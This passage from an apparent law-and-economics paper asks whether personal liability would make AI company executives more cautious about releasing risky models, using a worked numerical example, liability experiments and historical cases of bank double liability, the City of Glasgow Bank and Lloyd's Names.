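The models above leave open how an executive would respond to the threat of personal ruin. Suppose a firm is worth $8 billion, and its chief executive owns $80 million of its shares and $20 million of other property. Releasing the firm's new AI model now carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would bankrupt the firm. Delaying the release for more testing cuts the chance to 0.5% but costs 1.5% of the share value, which is $120 million for the firm and $1.2 million for the executive.

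A catastrophe leaves the executive with $20 million under limited liability and $0.1 million under personal liability. The $0.1 million represents the belongings that bankruptcy law lets a debtor keep. The example assumes that no insurance or indemnity covers the executive's liability.

A risk-neutral executive compares average wealth. Under limited liability, in millions of dollars, the two choices give

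Release: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 20 = 99.2

Delay: 0.995 × 98.8 + 0.005 × 20 = 98.4

The executive still releases the model. Personal liability puts another $19.9 million at risk, but delaying lowers the chance of losing it by only half a percentage point. That reduction is worth about $100,000, far less than the $1.2 million the executive would give up by delaying.

Most people are not risk-neutral about their whole fortune. Economists often represent caution with logarithmic utility, under which losing half of one's wealth is equally bad whether one starts with $100 million or $2 million. Under personal liability, such an executive compares

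Release: 0.99 × ln(100) + 0.01 × ln(0.1) = 4.536

Delay: 0.995 × ln(98.8) + 0.005 × ln(0.1) = 4.559

Delay now gives the higher figure. The table converts each choice into the certain sum that the executive would value equally.

| Executive | Left after a catastrophe | Value of releasing | Value of delaying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $20 million | $99.2 million | $98.4 million | Release |
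| Risk-neutral | $0.1 million | $99.0 million | $98.3 million | Release |
| Logarithmic | $20 million | $98.4 million | $98.0 million | Release |
| Logarithmic | $0.1 million | $93.3 million | $95.5 million | Delay |

Personal liability works in the last row because the executive fears ruin. The executive's decision changes only if a catastrophe would leave them with less than about $9 million, so a rule that took half of their other property would not change it. A trust or a spouse's account holding $10 million could have the same effect as abolishing the rule, provided the executive could still rely on the money.

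### Too much caution and too little

The executive's calculation does not include the size of the harm, so the executive delays regardless of whether the catastrophe would cost $10 billion or $100 billion.

For society, delay is worth its $120 million cost if the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, but not if it would cost $10 billion. Delay cuts the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, which prevents $500 million of expected harm in the first case and $50 million in the second. Even if the accident also destroyed the firm's $8 billion of value without compensating anyone, this would add only about $40 million to the benefit of delay.

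The same executive can also be too careless. With logarithmic utility, personal liability raises the most the executive would let the firm spend on the delay from about $81 million to about $341 million. If the delay cost $400 million, the executive would release the model without it, even though the delay would be worth $500 million for a $100 billion catastrophe. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, the delay would be worth $5 billion, but the executive's limit would still be about $341 million.

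In this example, a delay costing $120 million is worthwhile if the average catastrophe costs more than $24 billion. If catastrophes start at $8 billion, the value of the firm, and follow a Pareto distribution, the average exceeds $24 billion when the tail index is below 1.5. So if the tail is as heavy as estimates of cyber losses suggest, the executive's delay is justified on average, although many smaller catastrophes would not justify it. With a tail index of 2.5, the average is about $13 billion and the rule makes the executive too cautious.

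Easterbrook and Fischel warn that unlimited liability would make managers reject good projects, which is plausible for managers who cannot spread their risks. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that managers are overcautious about harms that surface ten or twenty years later, after the managers have left. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018) found in *For Richer, For Poorer* that New England bankers with less personal liability took more risk, which gives some historical support for the view that liability affects caution.

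### When the owners can pay for the risk

A bonus may easily overcome the executive's caution. About $2.3 million for releasing on time would persuade an executive with logarithmic utility to do so, even with personal liability and even though a catastrophe would wipe out the bonus too. Shareholders would gladly pay it, because under limited liability early release raises the expected value of their shares by about $79 million. This is the kind of adjustment through pay that Segerson and Tietenberg describe, and it would leave the victims with the same risk as before.

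Unlimited pro rata liability would remove the shareholders' reason to pay the bonus. If they were diversified and could pay all the damages, early release would add $500 million to their expected damages from a $100 billion catastrophe, so they would prefer to delay. With a $10 billion catastrophe, delay would save them only $50 million in expected damages, so they would prefer to release. They would make the right choice in both cases because their liability, unlike the executive's fear of ruin, grows with the harm.

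This comparison favours shareholder liability in principle, but it assumes that courts can collect the money, which Grundfest disputes. If courts cannot, personal liability for executives needs some limit on how far the firm can compensate them for the risk. A ban on release bonuses would be hard to enforce, because the firm could instead pay a higher salary or tie a grant of shares to a product deadline.

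### Who would still take the job

Personal liability may also change who runs dangerous companies. Hansmann and Kraakman expect managers who are liable for all of a firm's excess damages either to spend too much on safety or, more likely, to resign. They also warn that if the possible damages far exceed a manager's own property, someone with few assets might instead accept a very high salary to run extremely risky activities, because bankruptcy would cap the loss. Easterbrook and Fischel similarly suggest that a firm facing huge liabilities might find it cheaper to pay its managers for bearing the risk than to buy insurance, and might also reduce its own capital.

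Extending the example shows which candidates would take the job for the least extra pay. Suppose each candidate knows that a catastrophe would leave them with only $0.1 million, however much extra pay they had received. The table gives the minimum extra pay each would need to take the job.

| Candidate | Fortune | Chance of catastrophe, in the candidate's view | Extra pay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
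| Cautious (logarithmic) | $100 million | 1% | $7.2 million |
| Risk-neutral | $100 million | 1% | $1.0 million |
| Cautious, but thinks the danger remote | $100 million | 0.01% | $69,000 |
| Cautious, with less to lose | $1 million | 1% | $24,000 |

The executives whom personal liability would influence most would also be the most expensive to hire, so a board that wanted to save money would choose someone poorer, bolder or more optimistic about the technology. Optimists may be the hardest to screen out, because confidence that a model is safe could come from either good safety work or a failure to take the danger seriously. The threat of prison would remove the hiring advantage of being poor, but people who thought they would never be imprisoned would still have an advantage.

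Hansmann and Kraakman discuss a similar problem with owners they call "high rollers". If shareholders had unlimited liability, companies might sell their dangerous operations to people who would put most of their wealth into the business and leave little else for victims to claim. The buyers would need enough money to attract lenders, the skill to run the business, and a willingness to risk personal bankruptcy. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that enough such people exist to take over most industries, especially those that use specialised equipment, which lenders dislike because it is hard to resell. They worry more about businesses that use standard assets, such as ships and lorries. AI chips may also count as standard assets, because their owner can sell them or rent them out. But standard assets also make safety regulation easier, and requiring insurance would make the business less attractive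 to high rollers.

Glynn complains in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* that most scholars who considered making top officers liable for their companies' torts dismissed the idea with little analysis. The objection about selection is largely untested, and its strength depends on the details of the rule. For example, liability for a fixed multiple of past pay would frighten a wealthy candidate less than the risk of losing everything. It would also give executives less reason to delay release, since the executive with logarithmic utility in the example delays only when the loss is close to total.

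Selection can work in the other direction if people choose their own liability. Smart (1996) built a model to explain why British firms were slow to adopt limited liability after the law allowed it. Lenders may treat the choice of limited liability as a sign that a firm is more likely to default, so safer firms may keep unlimited liability to show that they are safe. An AI company's leaders could in principle send a similar signal by voluntarily accepting personal liability. The signal would be useful only if customers, lenders or insurers rewarded it, and if the leaders had not already moved their property out of claimants' reach. A law that imposed the same liability on everyone would remove the signal, because being liable would no longer distinguish careful leaders from reckless ones.

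## Laboratory experiments on limited liability and rare losses

The models above assume that people weigh the cost of care against what they could lose. Experimenters can check this by giving volunteers money, letting them pay to make a loss less likely, and varying how much of the loss they bear.

### Paying to protect someone else

In an early experiment by Kornhauser and Schotter (1990), *An Experimental Study of Single-Actor Accidents*, subjects chose how much to spend on preventing accidents. Under negligence, they kept steadily to the required standard over 35 rounds, as long as it was not set far above the best level of care. Under strict liability, they spent too much at first and too little by the end. This account comes from Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, who point out that the experiment's accidents had no real victims.

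Angelova and colleagues added victims to this kind of experiment. They recruited 192 students at the University of Jena in Germany, and 180 of them earned a place in the main experiment by doing sums. Each potential injurer had 40 units of money, worth about €6.70. In each of five rounds, there was a 5% chance of an accident that would cost another student in the room all their money. The injurer could pay one unit for care, which cut that chance to 1%. In half of the sessions the victim had 30 units, which the injurer could always repay. In the other half the victim had 50, which the injurer could not fully repay. The table shows how often, on average, students paid for care.

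| Rule | Injurer could repay all the harm | Injurer could not repay all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

In theory, people who care only about their own money would never pay to protect the victim without liability and would always pay with it. In the experiment, liability had a much smaller effect, partly because many students protected the victim even when they were not liable. Liability mainly changed the behaviour of students who described themselves as selfish. The two liability rules worked about equally well.

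Insolvency made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence about a developer that could pay for only a small part of a catastrophe. Under strict liability, one unit of care lowers the chance of an accident by four percentage points, so it is worth buying for anyone with more than 25 units to lose. The "insolvent" students always had at least 35 units, enough to repay 70% of the harm, so Shavell's model predicts that they would take care too. By contrast, the $20 billion developer in the earlier illustration could pay only 2% of a $1 trillion loss.

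*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* reports an experiment in which two firms jointly caused harm, and insolvency did reduce their safety spending. That spending reduced the size of the harm, whereas care in the Jena experiment reduced the probability of an accident. The result fits Dari Mattiacci and de Geest's argument that a firm gains nothing by reducing a loss if what remains would still bankrupt it. But sharing liability between two firms may also have affected their spending.

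Liability may influence even people who have little to lose from it. In *Laws and Norms*, participants could gain from actions that might cost strangers money. Some faced liability rules so weakly enforced that harmful actions were still profitable. Even these rules made participants give more weight to strangers' losses, and the effect seemed stronger under strict liability than under negligence. If executives react the same way, personal liability could make them more careful even when they could pay only a tiny part of the damage.

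Angelova and colleagues found a hint of the opposite effect. In the second half of their experiment, students paid for care more often when the victim had more to lose, but only if they faced no liability. Those who faced liability may have been thinking about their own bill instead of the victim's loss.

### Passing losses on to others

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking* (2013), studied 112 students at the University of Magdeburg. In each of ten rounds, a student had €1.50 and could lose €1 of it. Each cent the student spent on prevention lowered the chance of the loss by two percentage points, so spending 50 cents eliminated the risk. Under full liability, students bore their own losses, and each cent of prevention saved them two cents on average. Under the paper's version of limited liability, groups of four split every loss equally, so each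 cent saved the student who spent it only half a cent on average.

A student who cared only about money, and did not enjoy risk, would spend the full 50 cents under full liability and nothing under limited liability. Students actually spent 88% of the maximum under full liability and 57% under limited liability. Under limited liability, the share who spent nothing rose from 10% in the first round to 30% in the last, so a shorter experiment would have made limited liability look less harmful. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer cite a similar delay among insured American savings institutions, which took more risk than uninsured ones only after about five years of deposit insurance.

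Sharing a loss is different from having a cap on it, because the students still paid a quarter of any loss they caused, while a bankrupt company pays nothing towards further harm. The students' partners could also respond to frequent losses by spending less on prevention themselves, which strangers injured by a company cannot do.

People who can pass losses on to others may also convince themselves that the risk is small. In *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, subjects invested more in the same opportunity, and were more optimistic about it, when its failure could harm others. The proposed explanation is that optimism let them take the risk and still think well of themselves. But in experiments by Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019), limited liability increased risk-taking without changing beliefs.

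Personal liability might make executives more realistic about a model if their confidence in it comes partly from knowing that others will bear the loss. If Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa are right, liability would not change the executives' beliefs.

### Loan officers who paid for bad loans

Most of these experiments used students, but *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) studied about 200 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions on real applications for small business loans. Cole and colleagues already knew which borrowers had repaid, so they could pay the officers according to the results. The table shows the three main pay schemes, in rupees per loan. A typical officer earned about 125 rupees ($2.50) an hour in their regular job.

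| Scheme | Approves a loan that is repaid | Approves a loan that defaults | Declines the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Under the penalty scheme, officers were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a bad loan than under the baseline, but approved almost as many loans overall. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176. When officers had to pay to read more of an application, the penalty scheme led them to buy about one more section. The volume bonus raised approvals by about eight percentage points and led officers to rate the same applicants as safer.

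The penalty scheme also offered more for a good loan and nothing for declining one, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. Cole and colleagues tested limited liability more directly. Normally, an officer whose penalties exceeded the rewards did not have to pay the difference. In 163 sessions, officers instead received 200 rupees at the start and could lose all of it through bad decisions. They read more and approved slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant. Koudijs and colleagues, in their study of New England bankers, cite this experiment as evidence that greater liability leads to safer loans, but that claim fits the results of the penalty scheme better than those of the direct test.

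Delaying officers' pay by three months weakened the penalty scheme. They bought about half a section less than under the baseline, instead of 1.2 sections more. A court might take years to make an executive pay for an AI accident, so the threat of liability could have less effect than its size suggests. But officers approved more profitable loans when the volume bonus was delayed, so postponing a bonus for releasing an AI model might make an executive more careful.

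How much officers read depended more on the officer than on the pay scheme. Officers at the 75th percentile of effort read 45% more sections than those at the 25th, while the penalty scheme raised reading by 23%. Overconfident officers read less under every scheme, which supports the worry that personal liability could do harm if it filled dangerous companies with overconfident leaders. Cole and colleagues found little evidence that cautious officers responded more strongly to incentives than bold ones. But the sums were too small for caution about money to matter much, so this result does not refute the prediction that personal ruin would influence cautious executives most.

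### Losses that almost never happen

About one in six of the loan applications was for a loan known to have defaulted, and accidents in the Jena experiment had a 5% chance of happening in each round. An AI catastrophe might be much less likely than either, and people seem to treat very unlikely losses differently from more likely ones.

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked subjects to bid for insurance against losing $4, with the chance of loss varying from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some subjects bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. The same split appeared when the loss was $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

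*Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), an earlier report on this line of research, describes the procedure. Subjects watched the experimenters put 99 white poker chips and one red chip into a bag, and lost $40 if the red chip was drawn. The expected loss was 40 cents. The most common bid for insurance was about $1, and the second most common was zero. Subjects who insured every time spent about $100 over 100 rounds to avoid an average of one $40 loss, and many of them went broke.

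The report suggests that people first decide whether a small risk deserves any attention. Those who dismiss it bid nothing. The others start by imagining the loss and then adjust too little for how unlikely it is. If executives behave the same way, personal liability would have no effect on some and make others too cautious. Only a few people at an AI company can stop a release, so the company's response would depend on which group those people fell into.

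Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found a similar split with large sums of money and even smaller probabilities. Fewer people refused to pay for insurance when the chance of loss was ambiguous. But making an ambiguous chance 1,000 times larger barely changed how much people would pay, which depended much more on how worried they were.

Estimates of AI risk are also ambiguous, so this could be a serious problem for personal liability. In the release-or-delay example, further testing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. An executive who ignores a 1% risk sees no benefit in the tests. One who is terrified of it may be almost as frightened at 0.5% and might refuse to release the model even after testing. Neither would have much reason to pay for safety work that reduces the risk without removing it.

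In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, about 63% of participants in an online experiment made choices consistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, though they may have been following some other rule. They knew both the chance of a hurricane and the damage it would do. Figures this clear are rarely available for a new AI model.

According to *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation is that they ignore probabilities below some threshold. An executive who did the same would concentrate on common, minor faults, even if personally liable.

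None of these experiments could threaten subjects with ruin. Students in Jena could lose only what they had earned in the laboratory, and Cole and colleagues gave officers the money they put at risk because they could not ethically charge officers to take part. Yet in the release-or-delay example, the cautious executive waits only because of the prospect of ruin. Someone who would ignore a 1% chance of losing $40 might pay attention to the risk of losing a home.

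Most subjects also decided alone, whereas an executive has colleagues, lawyers and a board. These people might notice a risk the executive has dismissed, but they might equally share the executive's view. *High Stakes Decision Making* describes both firms and individuals that treat unlikely, very costly events as not worth worrying about.

Experience can make a rare risk look even smaller. In the poker-chip experiments, bids drifted down during long runs of white chips and rose after a red one, although the odds never changed. An executive who released 20 models, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, would have an 82% chance of seeing no catastrophe. After such a run, the threat of personal liability might seem empty. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, suggest showing people the total risk over a longer period, here 18%. They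 think this could encourage people to buy flood insurance, but say it is an open question whether the effect lasts.

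## Bank owners and managers who risked their own property

From 1817 until the 1930s, most bank shares in the United States carried double liability, so the owner of a $100 share could owe up to $100 more from personal savings if the bank failed. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) quotes Senator Sherman, an architect of the national banking system of 1864, who said the rule should keep shareholders and directors from "engaging in hazardous operations". The paper notes that the extra money arrives only after a bank has failed, so it cannot keep the bank solvent. If banks with double liability failed less often, their managers or depositors must have behaved differently.

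According to Koudijs and colleagues, when a national bank failed, the Comptroller of the Currency (the federal bank regulator) sold its assets and billed the shareholders for any shortfall, in proportion to their holdings. Shareholders who knew that the bank was insolvent could not escape liability by transferring their shares, because the courts treated such transfers as void. Examiners also monitored shareholders' wealth. One noted that every shareholder of a bank in Danville was worth at least three times the par value of their stock. Even so, the Comptroller eventually collected only 41% of the $6.8 million billed to shareholders between 1870 and 1879. Some shareholders were insolvent themselves, and others could not be found.

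### Bankers whose wives' property was safe

Koudijs and colleagues provide the closest historical test of personal liability for managers. They compared New England bank presidents who were all subject to double liability but had different amounts of family property at stake.

These presidents held large stakes in their banks. Where records survive, the typical president owned 12% of the shares. Presidents received a flat salary with no bonus, and boards often left the decisions to them.

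Under the common law, a wife's movable property became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws covered only later marriages, because the US Constitution forbids states to impair existing contracts. Two bank presidents of the same age in the same county could therefore have different amounts to lose because one had married before the law and the other after it. A husband could not get the same protection by transferring his own property to his wife.

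About a quarter of the presidents had married after the law, so it protected their wives' property. Nearly half of these men had remarried after an earlier wife died, which is unlikely to reflect their willingness to take risks. If wives owned half of the household's property, a double-liability claim would have taken some of the wife's half in about 55% of cases.

The table compares banks in the same county. It uses the results for 413 banks after 1873 and annual data for earlier years. A financial panic in 1873 started a depression that lasted until 1878.

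| Measure | Average bank | Difference if the president's wife's property was shielded |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per dollar of capital, before the panic | $1.34 | 9 cents more |
| Bad loans written down, as a share of all loans, before the panic | under 0.5% | 0.4 points less |
| Loans above the limit for one borrower, as a share of 1873 loans | 6% | 4 points more |
| Mortgages, as a share of 1873 loans | 4% | 3 points more |
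| Total profit from 1873 to 1878, as a share of capital | 26% | 4 points less |
| Deposits in 1878 compared with 1873 | about 1% higher | 12% lower than at other banks |
| Loans in 1878 compared with 1873 | about 10% lower | 8% lower than at other banks |

Banks with shielded presidents had no more overdue loans than other banks, but they wrote off fewer of them. A bank that wrote off a loan usually had to cut its dividend. A president who renewed the loan instead could keep the dividend and hope that the borrower recovered. The differences in write-downs and profits are less certain than most of the others, because they are statistically significant only at the 10% level.

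The loans that broke the rules are better evidence of concealment. National banks could not lend on mortgages, and they could not lend one person more than 10% of the bank's capital on personal security. Many loans of both kinds appeared in the books only after the panic, when examiners looked harder. Some presidents had disguised them as safe commercial paper. However, some of the mortgages may have been legal, because a bank could take a mortgage as extra security for a loan that had gone bad.

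Banks' leverage in 1873 explains little of the later damage. When Koudijs and colleagues controlled for it, the differences in profits, deposits and lending shrank by only 6% to 13%. The presidents' choice of loans and their response to the panic probably mattered more. An outsider who looked only at a bank's ratio of loans to capital would have missed most of the risk.

The failure of Elijah Drew's bank shows how the Massachusetts law shielded a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Drew founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and owned about 15% of it. His wife, whom he had married after the law passed, inherited $250,000 in 1873. Drew disguised risky loans, renewed bad ones and paid a dividend against an examiner's advice. After the bank collapsed in 1877, the Comptroller claimed $140,000 from him but recovered nothing, because the mortgages on his main asset, a hotel,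 exceeded its value. His wife had promised to support the bank but withdrew the offer when she learned the size of the losses.

The release-or-delay example implied that money in a spouse's account could cancel the effect of personal liability. Koudijs and colleagues' model similarly predicts that a banker with logarithmic utility switches to riskier deposits and loans once a large enough part of the household's wealth is safe. The data fit this prediction, since the effects on leverage and later losses were strongest where the wife came from a richer family than her husband. However, the measure of family wealth is rough because it uses the average property that people with the same surname and birth state reported in the 1850 census.

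Koudijs and colleagues tested whether risk-loving men had sought out riskier banks or delayed their weddings until the law passed. They found no sign that future bankers timed their marriages. Banks with more leverage were slightly more likely to appoint shielded presidents, but the difference was not statistically significant. In banks that changed president, the effect on leverage was about half as large and significant only at the 10% level, but this comparison has little statistical power because there were only 142 usable changes.

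Exposed bankers could also have been too cautious and refused good loans. To test this, Koudijs and colleagues studied whether about 900 manufacturers used steam power in 1870, because a steam engine required a large investment. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have one, but it made no difference how much of that capital was under shielded presidents. The test covers only one technology in one year, and Koudijs and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Waikar (2018), in *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?*, quotes Koudijs as calling the right amount of liability "a tricky problem". The extra fall in lending after 1873 suggests that too little liability also hurt borrowers.

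These estimates come from the 2018 working paper. The 2021 *Journal of Finance* article by Koudijs and colleagues reaches the same conclusions and also describes some of the loans as fraudulent.

### Double liability in the Great Depression

The Depression of the 1930s allows a comparison of many more banks. National banks had double liability everywhere, but the rule for state-chartered banks varied by state. Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state banks across six states with ordinary limited liability and six neighbouring states with double liability. They matched banks of similar size within the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve Banks responded differently to the crisis. They also used national banks in the same states to check whether local conditions explained the results.

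Distress was 29% more frequent among banks with limited liability. Aldunate and colleagues counted a bank as distressed if it closed permanently or temporarily, if another bank took it over, or if it had to issue shares to replace lost capital. Limited-liability banks were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over.

Before the Depression, however, limited-liability banks did not have more leverage or less cash. They may have made riskier loans, or taken bigger gambles once they started to lose money. Depositors may also have been quicker to withdraw their money from them.

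Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018), in *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They studied New York, where state banks had double liability, and New Jersey, where state banks did not. Every bank in the study belonged to the Federal Reserve and followed the same capital and reserve rules. Anderson and colleagues measured the gap between state and national banks in each state and compared the two gaps, which removes differences between the states that affected all banks equally.

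From 1925 to mid-1929, double-liability banks had slightly less cash and capital relative to their assets than limited-liability banks, though the difference was not statistically significant. During the Depression, limited-liability banks lost deposits faster than double-liability banks, by 2.75 percentage points every six months. This is a large difference, since the typical bank's deposits shrank by 2.79% over the same interval. Limited-liability banks also paid higher interest on deposits, which suggests depositors wanted compensation for the extra risk.

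Anderson and colleagues explain the results with a model in which double liability has two opposite effects. Shareholders prefer safer loans because they have more to lose. But depositors are slower to withdraw their money after bad news because less of it is at risk, so bankers can take more risk.

To illustrate the second effect, suppose depositors can withdraw $1 now or leave it in the bank and receive $1.20 if the bank survives. The bank has a 95% chance of surviving if it made good loans and a 75% chance if it made bad ones, and a failed bank has nothing left for depositors. With limited liability, depositors withdraw when they are more than 58% sure that the loans are bad. If shareholders must pay in 20 cents per dollar of deposits after a failure, depositors wait until they are 75% sure. If shareholders must pay in 50 cents, depositors never withdraw, because they expect to get back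 more than $1 on average even if the loans are bad.

The two Depression studies reached different conclusions from similar findings. Both found that limited-liability banks held about as much cash and capital as the others before the crisis but lost more deposits during it. Anderson and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to depositors watching more closely, while Aldunate and colleagues think the banks were in worse health. Aldunate and colleagues also note that deposit figures exist only for banks that survived, so the worst cases are missing.

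The larger study is stronger evidence about whether banks failed, because it counts failures directly and covers twelve states instead of two. It is weaker evidence about whether managers were more careful, because depositors who expect shareholders to pay are less likely to run, and this alone could have saved some banks. The New York and New Jersey study considers this possibility, but it measures caution only by cash and capital ratios, which missed most of the risk in New England. The New England study is the best of the three for judging managers' own decisions because it compares individual presidents within the same county. Calmer depositors cannot explain why some presidents wrote off fewer bad loans or made more illegal ones.

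Other research is mixed. According to Aldunate and colleagues, Richard Grossman found that limited-liability states had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, and Kris Mitchener found no significant relationship in county data for 1929 to 1933. Both Depression studies appear to remain working papers.

Bank managers in the 1920s usually owned large stakes in their banks. In a summary of *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate therefore suggests that double liability worked mainly through these managers. If so, imposing it on the scattered shareholders of a modern company might achieve much less.

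### Unlimited liability at the City of Glasgow Bank

Unlimited liability exposes owners to much larger losses than double liability, but it did not prevent one of the worst bank failures in British history. The City of Glasgow Bank closed in October 1878 with debts £5.2 million greater than its assets. Button, Knott and colleagues explain in *Desperate adventurers and men of straw* that four borrowers had received three-quarters of its loans. The bank's accounts hid the losses and showed £1.5 million of equity.

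All 1,819 shareholders of the City of Glasgow Bank had unlimited liability. After the bank failed, the liquidators first demanded £500 for each £100 share, which only a third of shareholders could pay in full. They then demanded another £2,250 per share. Because each shareholder was liable for what the others could not pay, the third who had met the first demand covered almost three-quarters of the shortfall. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay (2024), in *The City of Glasgow Bank failure and the case for liability reform*, report that only 254 shareholders remained solvent.

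The rule also hurt the healthy Caledonian Bank, which had accepted £400 of the shares as security for a loan to a whisky distillery and become their registered owner. When its own shareholders began to sell, the liquidators forced it to stop trading so that poorer investors could not replace them. The Caledonian eventually owed only £11,000 on the shares, but the stoppage cost it about £63,000 more. Under pro rata liability, which Hansmann and Kraakman favour, it would have known its maximum bill from the start.

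Unlimited liability got depositors all their money back, but it failed as a deterrent, partly because most of the people who were liable had no control over the bank. Shareholders voted for directors at an annual meeting, and the only financial information they received was a balance sheet the directors had prepared. Hansmann and Kraakman expect shareholder liability to influence managers through the share price, but the bank's share price barely fell before the collapse. Investors did not know about the losses, and the bank may have supported the price by buying its own shares.

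The seven executive directors did have control and could inspect the books, but some may have had little left to lose. Each had to own only £900 of stock. One, Lewis Potter, had cut his holding from £10,000 to £1,200, and another had borrowed from the bank to buy the shares he needed to become a director. Four of the seven owed the bank money, one of them more than £73,000. Goodhart and Postel-Vinay do not know how much other property the directors had, so they cannot be sure that these holdings and debts affected the directors' decisions.

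Directors who are already ruined have a reason to keep lending to a failing borrower, because they are saved if it recovers and lose nothing more if it doesn't. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. The threat of prison should have discouraged even directors with no money, but these directors may have expected not to be caught. A court sentenced two of them to 18 months for falsifying the accounts and the other five to eight months for publishing accounts they knew to be false.

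Parliament responded in 1879 with a law that made it easier for banks to limit their shareholders' liability and required external audits. The number of British banks with unlimited liability fell from 89 in 1869 to two in 1889. Joseph McKenna, a member of Parliament, proposed that directors should remain fully liable until a year after they left, since they were the only owners "who could not be deceived". The Chancellor rejected the idea because he thought it would discourage good candidates.

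Goodhart and Postel-Vinay think this fear was exaggerated. Unlimited banks had attracted wealthy shareholders and capable directors for decades, partly because unlimited liability inspired trust. Acheson and Turner (2008), in *The death blow to unlimited liability in Victorian Britain*, used ownership records to test the belief that people of modest means had come to own the big banks. Button and colleagues report that few shareholders of the major Scottish banks were poor before the failure, and that the proportion did not rise immediately afterwards. Directors could veto share sales, and former owners remained liable for a time, so rich shareholders could not easily pass the risk to poor ones. An AI company whose shares trade freely would lack the directors' veto.

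The case of the Glasgow director who borrowed to buy his shares slightly supports the Chancellor's view. He probably got the job because he already knew about the bank's troubles and was willing to join anyway.

Goodhart and Postel-Vinay propose keeping limited liability for ordinary shareholders but making insiders liable for a fixed multiple of what they had earned, perhaps three times for the chief executive and twice for board members. In return, insiders would receive higher pay in good years. A revised version, *The case for tiered liability* (2025), keeps the proposal but still calls it a complex matter.

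About 300 French companies, including Michelin and Hermès, have a legal form that gives managers unlimited liability and investors limited liability. In exchange, shareholders can rarely dismiss the managers. A loophole allows a limited company to act as the manager, which shields the people behind it from unlimited liability.

### The Names of Lloyd's of London

Until the 1990s, most of the capital at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, came from wealthy individuals called Names, who joined syndicates and shared in their profits and losses. HMRC's *Introduction to Lloyd's* explains that each Name had unlimited personal liability for a share of each syndicate's losses. Unlike the Glasgow shareholders, a Name therefore did not have to pay another's share. There were 26,568 Names in 1991, according to Kristof and Kaye (1991).

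Lloyd's incurred £8 billion of liabilities between 1988 and 1992, an average of about £300,000 for each of the Names of 1991. The losses were spread very unevenly, and the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that they wiped out the personal assets of hundreds of investors. The claims came from hurricanes, earthquakes, oil rig explosions and American asbestos lawsuits, and underwriters had charged too little to cover them.

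A practice known as the spiral concentrated the losses. An insurer that feared a large claim could pay a reinsurer to cover everything above a certain amount. The reinsurer could then buy similar cover from another syndicate, which might buy its own from a third. After a catastrophe, the claim passed from one syndicate to the next, and some of it returned to syndicates that had already paid. With each round, more syndicates used up their cover, until a few had to pay much of the claim themselves. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) describes the spiral's unwinding as a key factor in the Lloyd's crisis.

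Most Names did not choose these risks. Professional agents placed them in syndicates, and underwriters decided which insurance to sell. The Independent reported a judgement that agents were negligent in placing Names on the Gooda Walker syndicates, which did a lot of spiral business. According to The Independent's *Of fear and loathing in Lime Street*, a Name's fortunes depended largely on the agent. But some Names had clamoured to join the riskier syndicates because they paid better.

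Names also learned about their losses slowly, because Lloyd's published its results three years late. By the time the first bad results arrived, even a Name who wanted to leave a badly run syndicate might have been liable for several more years of dangerous contracts. Names had a strong reason to monitor their agents because their liability was unlimited, but they had very few means of doing so.

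### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

A founder who runs an AI company and owns much of it is more like a New England bank president than a Glasgow shareholder or a typical Name. The New England evidence suggests that such a founder would take less risk if more of their property were at stake, even if their liability were capped at a modest amount. It also suggests that liability would have to extend to property held by a spouse or in a trust. The law should also take into account the executive's debts because, as the case of the Glasgow directors shows, someone who has borrowed heavily may have little to lose.

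Under double liability, a bank president owed the money if the bank failed, whether or not he had seen the failure coming. Unlike a rule that covers only known dangers, double liability also gave bankers no reason to stay ignorant. This may help explain why presidents with more at stake wrote off more of their bad loans.

Bankers had far more experience than AI executives with the losses they were supposed to prevent. Loans go bad every year, and between 1876 and 1878 New England's national banks wrote off an amount equal to 12.5% of their 1873 loans. A bank president could learn which loans were dangerous, and an examiner could check them once a year. AI executives have no similar record of catastrophes to learn from. The insurance experiments showed that some people ignore rare losses altogether, and the bank studies cannot show whether personal liability would make such people take the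 risk seriously.

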